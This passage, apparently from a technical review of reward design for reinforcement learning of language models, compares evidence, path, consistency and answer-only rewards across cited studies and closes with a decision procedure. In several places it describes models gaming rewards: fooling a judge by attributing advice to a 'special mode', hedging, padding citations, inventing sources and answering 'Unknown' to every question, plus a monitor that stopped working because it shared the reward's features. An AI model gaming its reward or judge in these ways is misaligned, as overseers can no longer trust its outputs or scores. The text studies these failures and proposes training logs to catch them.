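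*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used this repair in a task unrelated to evidence. Its models satisfied a simple judge by attributing their advice to a special mode instead of giving it outright. The judge was then given a separate verdict for hedged responses, which earned zero reward. The result shows that models can exploit a judge in this way, but not how often evidence rewards lead to hedging.

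A model may be gaming the reward with vague language if it makes fewer firm claims without becoming more accurate in those it still makes. A low share of firm claims is not a fault in itself, since some uncertainty is honest. If there is an outcome to score against, asking the model for a probability and scoring it with a proper scoring rule removes the advantage of vagueness.

### What to log during training

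A monitor should measure something that the reward doesn't. Sahoo and Shenk designed a score to detect responses that merely look like legal writing, but it used the same features as their reward and depended mostly on length. After training, nearly every response scored close to the maximum, so the score no longer distinguished good responses from bad ones.

The most direct check is to compare the reward with a trusted score on the model's latest responses. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy for all 100 training steps, which is good evidence that the model was not inflating the reward. The responses must be recent because a scorer that was accurate at the start may overrate the kinds of response the model learns later. For evidence rewards, people or a stronger judge can provide the trusted score by checking a small sample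 at regular intervals.

The trusted score should also cover qualities that the reward leaves out. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, training with checklists made answers more complete but reduced their factual accuracy, brevity and relevance, even with a strong judge. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of scorer errors, notes that judges who didn't see the checklists preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts.

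Automatic audits may reduce how much people need to read. *Checking the Checkers* reports that an auditing agent flagged all six gamed runs in one experiment, but that figure doesn't measure how often it would flag a sound run. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides a way to test such tools by planting known biases in a judge and checking whether the tool detects the resulting behaviour.

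Monitors that read the model's reasoning need extra care, because rewarding the reasoning text can make it a less reliable record of how the model decided.

Because no threshold suits every task, it is more useful to compare each number with its value at the start of training and its value in an answer-only run on the same questions.

| Possible problem | What to log | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
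| Padding | Citations per response, with precision and coverage as separate numbers | Citations rise and precision falls, even if responses don't get longer |
| Repetition | Distinct points as a share of all points, and the share of repeated text | The distinct share falls, or the evidence reward rises while accuracy falls |
| Invented sources | Share of citations that match a supplied document or a database entry | The share falls, or the same unfamiliar source appears in answers to unrelated questions |
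| Missing answers | Share of usable answers, and share of responses that reach the length limit | Usable answers become rarer as more responses reach the limit |
| Saying less | Number of supported claims, and coverage of a fixed checklist | The supported share rises while the number of supported claims falls |
| Excessive caution | "I don't know" responses to questions the model answered correctly before training | The number rises |
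| Hedging | Share of firm claims, and how often they are right | Firm claims become rarer but no more accurate |
| Overgenerous scorer | Reward minus a trusted score, on a fresh sample of responses | The gap widens |
| No learning signal | Share of groups in which every rollout earns the same reward | The share approaches 100% while the trusted score is still low |

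## Choosing between task-specific and generic rewards

A task-specific reward takes more preparation than a generic one, because someone has to define the relevant evidence before training starts. The generic options are a reward for correct answers, terms for format and length, a judge model's rating of the reasoning, and a bonus for giving the same answer when a question is reworded. Few experiments compare the two kinds with everything else held equal. Pan and colleagues note that it is hard to attribute a gain to a reward when the algorithm, the data and the sampling also affect the result.

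### ARENA and multi-step questions

Ren, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Effective and Transparent RAG*, compare a task-specific reward with generic GRPO. In ARENA, their method, the model receives a question with 10 or 20 Wikipedia paragraphs. It lists the numbers of the useful ones, explains its reasoning and gives a short answer. The reward is

reward = format + correctness + evidence + bonus

Format and correctness are worth 1 point each. Evidence is worth 1 point if the model's list exactly matches the human annotators' list, 0.5 if the lists partly overlap, and 0 otherwise. A rollout with full marks on all three gets a 10-point bonus.

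The bonus changes which rollouts the training encourages. The table shows a group of four correctly formatted rollouts.

| Answer | Evidence listed | Reward without bonus | Advantage | Reward with bonus | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Exact match | 3 | +1.26 | 13 | +1.72 |
| Correct | Some | 2.5 | +0.63 | 2.5 | −0.41 |
| Wrong | Some | 1.5 | −0.63 | 1.5 | −0.61 |
| Wrong | None | 1 | −1.26 | 1 | −0.71 |

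With the bonus, training makes a correct answer with an incomplete list less likely whenever another rollout in the group gets everything right. This pushes the model towards complete evidence, but it heavily penalizes the model for mistakes in the annotators' list. For example, a model that also cites an unlisted copy of a needed fact earns 2.5 instead of 13.

Ren and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on 25,000 questions. Their baseline used GRPO with rewards only for format and correct answers. The table shows the share of exactly correct answers on 500 test questions from each set. It also includes results for two models from other groups that read the same paragraphs.

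| Model | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion, no training | 48.4% | 33.4% | 25.2% |
| The same with generic GRPO | 53.4% | 62.0% | 33.2% |
| The same with ARENA | 62.8% | 66.0% | 40.0% |
| R1-Searcher, 7 billion | 59.0% | 63.2% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion, no training | 58.2% | 65.2% | 33.6% |

ARENA beat generic GRPO by 9.4, 4.0 and 6.8 points. With 500 questions per set, a gap of less than about six points could be due to chance, so only the 9.4-point and 6.8-point leads are convincing.

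The evidence reward may not explain all of those leads, because ARENA also changed the output format and the penalty for drifting from the reference model. The usual penalty had spiked to extreme values during training. Ren and colleagues tested ARENA without the new penalty, but they didn't test ARENA's format and penalty with an answer-only reward, which would have isolated the evidence reward's effect.

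Other choices had effects of similar size. The newer Qwen3 model came within a point of ARENA on 2WikiMultiHopQA without training on the task. Scoring answers by word overlap instead of exact match during training raised ARENA's MuSiQue result from 40.0% to 43.8%, a gain more than half as large as its lead over generic GRPO, but lowered its HotpotQA result from 62.8% to 60.0%.

One test question asks which party the Kansas secretary of commerce and housing belonged to under the state's 42nd governor. One paragraph identifies the governor as Joan Finney. Another describes Bob Knight as a Republican mayor who served as secretary under Finney, a Democrat. The generic model wrote that the paragraphs gave no information about the secretary's party and answered "Democratic". The ARENA model cited both paragraphs and correctly answered "Republican". However, it also reasoned that Knight must be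 a Republican because a Democratic governor had appointed him, which doesn't follow. The response still gets the full reward because no term in the reward checks the reasoning.

### Covering the facts in a knowledge graph

Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, build medical multiple-choice questions from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts such as which drug treats which disease. Each question comes from a chain of links, so the chain can serve as the list of what the reasoning should mention. The path reward is

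path reward = 1.2 × coverage + 0.3 if at least two of the chain's words appear

where coverage is the share of the words naming the chain's diseases, drugs and other items that appear in the reasoning. A penalty for repetition can reduce the reward.

Kansal and Jha also tried a generic reward for "thinking quality". Half of it depends on whether the reasoning is longer than 20 characters, 30% on words such as "first" and "therefore", and 20% on numbered lists. They report that it often led to reward hacking, which is unsurprising because a model can earn it without producing any useful reasoning. We can infer little from this result about judge models, which can at least assess the content of the reasoning. Kansal and Jha give no accuracy figure for this reward on its own.

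They first trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate 19,660 worked examples, then trained it with GRPO on 5,000 more questions. The test set had 3,675 questions.

| Reward in GRPO | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No GRPO | 70.9% |
| Correctness (right 1, wrong 0) | 79.5% |
| Correctness (right 0.1, wrong −1) | 79.5% |
| Path only | 79.3% |
| Path + correctness (right 1, wrong 0) | 68.0% |
| Path + correctness (right 0.1, wrong −1) | 82.2% |
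| Path, correctness, thinking quality and similarity to a stronger model's reasoning | 55.2% |

The best combination beat correctness alone by 2.7 points. Kansal and Jha attribute this gain to the path reward together with the heavier penalty for wrong answers. But the path and correctness combinations with the lighter and heavier penalties are almost the same reward under GRPO. The difference between a right and a wrong answer is 1 in one version and 1.1 in the other, and they used only two rollouts per question, so only which rollout scored higher matters. The heavier penalty should therefore hardly matter, and it made no difference when correctness was the only reward.

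Yet the two combinations ended 14 points apart. Chance variation between training runs or some other difference in the set-up is a more plausible cause than the formula, and either could also explain the 2.7-point lead.

Other results also weaken the case for the path reward. When Kansal and Jha skipped the imitation stage, correctness alone beat path plus correctness by 1.8 to 3.3 points at all three training sizes. Their 14-billion-parameter model, trained with the best combination, scored 83.6%, compared with 76.0% after imitation alone, and gained most on questions with longer chains than any in training. But they report no GRPO run of this size with correctness alone, and for the smaller model, correctness alone provided 8.7 of the 11.3 points gained over imitation.

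A model also doesn't always need the chain to answer correctly. One test question concerns a 17-year-old with bone cancer whose doctor is considering drugs to help her regain muscle. The correct answer is that some anabolic steroids can cause birth defects. The chain behind the question passes through brain tumours and the drug hydroxycarbamide, but the trained model answered correctly without mentioning either. It also wrote that a 17-year-old is not yet of childbearing age, an error that counting matching words can't detect.

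### Process rewards that did not help

*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (Liu, Dhole and colleagues, 2025) trained three Qwen models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters on two artificial tasks. In the first, the model works out the price of a dish from statements that compare the prices of other dishes. Half the questions lack a necessary statement, so the right answer to them is "Unknown". In the second, the model decides whether a conclusion follows from a set of if-then rules. Answerable questions require a long chain of statements, so these tasks resemble the case where rewards for intermediate steps should help most.

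Liu and colleagues tried three sources of process rewards: a judge model, a rule that compared intermediate values with the true ones, and measures of the model's uncertainty while it wrote. They also varied how they divided the reasoning into steps and whether the answer and the reasoning received separate rewards. None of these attempts gave a useful learning signal for any model on either task. They report no scores for these attempts, so we can't tell how close any of them came to working.

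The result is evidence against task-specific rewards as well as generic ones, because the rule for intermediate values used facts specific to the task. Liu and colleagues add that plausible process rewards for the two tasks differed substantially.

The failures probably occurred because the models almost never solved the harder questions. Under ordinary GRPO, all three learned to answer "Unknown" to every price question, which is right half the time. Two changes that kept the same reward worked much better. One was to train on easier questions first. The other, called ANCHOR, adds a correct worked solution to every group of rollouts, so that at least one rollout has a positive advantage when all the model's own attempts fail.

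| Task | Model | Ordinary GRPO | Easier questions first | ANCHOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | 0.6 billion | 50.0% | 50.0% | 60.6% |
| | 1.7 billion | 50.0% | 97.1% | 99.3% |
| | 3 billion | 50.0% | 94.1% | 65.7% |
| Rules | 0.6 billion | 61.0% | 87.0% | 83.0% |
| | 1.7 billion | 78.3% | 90.7% | 86.0% |
| | 3 billion | 50.3% | 89.0% | 78.3% |

Whether training on easier questions first works depends on how difficult those questions are. When Liu and colleagues used price questions with eight dishes instead of five in the first stage, the three-billion-parameter model failed to learn at either stage.

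### Consistency across rewordings

A consistency reward needs no evidence labels. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) tested one on questions about order. The model reads shuffled statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and says whether one person is in front of another. A reworded version may say that Bob is behind Amy. A correct answer earns 1 point. An answer can also earn up to a quarter of a point for agreeing with the answers to other versions more often than chance would predict.

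In the first runs, the bonus had no effect. The program calculated each answer's advantage by comparing four answers to the same version. Because the answers were all yes or no, all the correct answers in a group received one reward and all the wrong answers received another. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancelled the bonus, just as it can cancel the weight of a coverage reward.

Jiang and Zhai then put all 16 answers to the four versions in one group for comparison and removed the division by the standard deviation, so that the bonus could have an effect. The bonus changed the direction of the updates by only about three degrees, because the majority answer was almost always the correct one. It raised agreement between versions by 1.8 percentage points with one random seed and 0.2 with another, while changing the seed alone moved agreement by 1.3 to 2.8 points.

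The correctness reward improved consistency far more. On 12 kinds of relation that the nine-billion-parameter Qwen model had not seen in training, agreement rose from 60.0% to 83.5% with one seed and 81.3% with the other. Since the bonus was inactive in these runs, the gain came from rewarding correct answers.

Consistency is also a poor measure of how much evidence a model uses. The two people in each question stand at opposite ends of the order, so a model could answer every version correctly by using a single statement about one of them, out of 1,023 statements. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy either. When Jiang and Zhai disabled four small components of another Qwen model, agreement rose from 81.0% to 93.0%, but accuracy fell from 64.5% to 59.0% on the original questions and from 59.5% to 52.0% on the reworded ones.

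### How much the weights matter

Some tasks have no single correct answer to reward. *MedCaseAgent* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) trains a nine-billion-parameter model to plan reports on patients with rare diseases. The model receives notes and images, searches the medical literature, and decides where each finding and source belongs. The reward has six terms.

| What the term checks | Weight |
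|---|---|
| Searches find the published article behind the patient's notes | 0.2 |
| Citations are valid and overlap with the retrieved literature | 0.2 |
| The plan covers the patient's findings and the required sections | 0.2 |
| Overall quality, from a fixed formula or a judge's stored score | 0.2 |
| Tool calls are valid | 0.1 |
| Structure and image placement | 0.1 |

Most of these terms are specific to case reports, but they need little labelling. The researchers extracted the notes from published reports, so they already knew which article each search should find. The system hides that article when it writes the report. The coverage term is simple because it treats every finding in the notes as relevant.

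Chu and colleagues compared four sets of weights, starting from the same model each time. The average of four evaluation measures varied by only 1.03 points across the sets, and the weights in the table gave the highest average, 71.68. Removing the term for finding the source article lowered the average to 69.83 and reduced the share of cases in which the model recognized what was new about the patient from 59.1% to 55.8%.

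Choosing the right terms may therefore matter more than tuning their weights. The evidence is weak, though, because the 1.85-point drop is no larger than some of the differences between seeds in Jiang and Zhai's experiment, and the result covers only four weightings of one reward. Other tasks can be more sensitive to the weights, as when a larger evidence weight erased EAPO's gain over answer-only training.

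### Costs, transfer and accuracy

Evidence lists take the least work to make when researchers build questions from evidence they have already chosen, as with Kansal and Jha's chains. Real users' questions don't come with a list, and if a person takes five minutes to mark the evidence for each one, 5,000 questions take about 417 hours. Judge models reduce this work, but Pan and colleagues warn that these models can be biased towards their own outputs or towards a response because of its position in a comparison.

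Once a list exists, checking it takes almost no computation. Kansal and Jha's training runs on 5,000 questions took about 12 hours on eight GPUs with or without the path reward. Judge models and removal tests need extra model runs, and a consistency reward needs answers to several versions of each question.

A generic reward is easier to reuse, but a model trained with it won't necessarily do better on new tasks. When Ren and colleagues left HotpotQA out of ARENA's training data, the model scored 56.8% on it, compared with 62.8% when it was included and 48.4% without any training. For 2WikiMultiHopQA, the figures were 57.8%, 66.0% and 33.4%. Much of the improvement carried over, but Ren and colleagues didn't run the same test with generic GRPO, so it is unclear which reward produces a model that transfers better.

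Task-specific rewards also vary widely in how they affect accuracy. LongRLVR's evidence reward produced large gains on long documents, ECA gained one to five points over answer-only GRPO, and GLoC-EHR's evidence terms did not change prediction quality.

| Reward | Labels | Extra computation | Use on a new task | Ways to game it | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Known answers | None | Needs checkable answers | Guessing, memory, shortcuts | Often large if the model sometimes succeeds |
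| Format and length | None | Almost none | Works unchanged | Empty structure, filler | Little evidence of a benefit alone |
| General judge of reasoning | None, or examples for training the judge | At least one judge run per group | Works unchanged, but the judge may be less reliable | Text that appeals to the judge | No useful signal in Liu and colleagues' tests |
| Consistency | None for agreement itself | Answers to several versions | Needs rewordings with the same meaning | The same answer to everything | No clear gain beyond variation between seeds |
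| Task's own evidence | A list or another definition of relevance | Little for a list, more for removal tests | Needs a new definition | Padding, naming facts without using them | From losses to gains of more than ten points |

### A decision procedure

The order of these steps puts the cheaper remedies first.

1. Check whether the task has an answer that a program or a reliable grader can score. If it doesn't, reward the parts that a program can check, and have people read a sample of the results. Rare-disease reports are an example, since a program can check whether the plan includes each finding and whether each cited article exists.

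2. Sample 8 or 16 responses to each question. If nearly every group fails, add easier questions or worked solutions before designing another reward. This is the situation in Liu and colleagues' price task, where both changes helped and process rewards didn't.

3. Train briefly with the answer-only reward. If accuracy rises and users need only the answer, keep that reward. In Jiang and Zhai's ordering task, a user who wants to know who is in front has no need for a list of statements, and correctness alone raised accuracy on unfamiliar relations from 61.4% to 87.6%.

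4. If users need the evidence, or if coverage stops rising while important facts are still missing, look for a trustworthy list of relevant passages. If one exists, reward coverage and precision, and give most of that reward only when the answer is correct. The question about the Kansas official suits this approach because annotators marked the two necessary paragraphs. Partial credit is safer than ARENA's large bonus when the list may omit copies of a fact.

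5. If there is no such list but a program can compare statements with their sources, reward distinct, supported statements. Build a reference list for a small test set to see what the model leaves out. Predictions from patient records, as in GLoC-EHR, fit here.

6. If neither a list nor a reliable checker exists, keep the answer-only reward and spend the effort on labelling a test set. An example is a collection of old letters in a dialect that the available judge models often misread. A reward from such a judge would teach the model to repeat the judge's mistakes.

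7. Compare the new reward with the answer-only reward over several seeds, as in the test protocol, and drop it if its benefit is no larger than the variation between seeds. Jiang and Zhai's consistency bonus fails this test.
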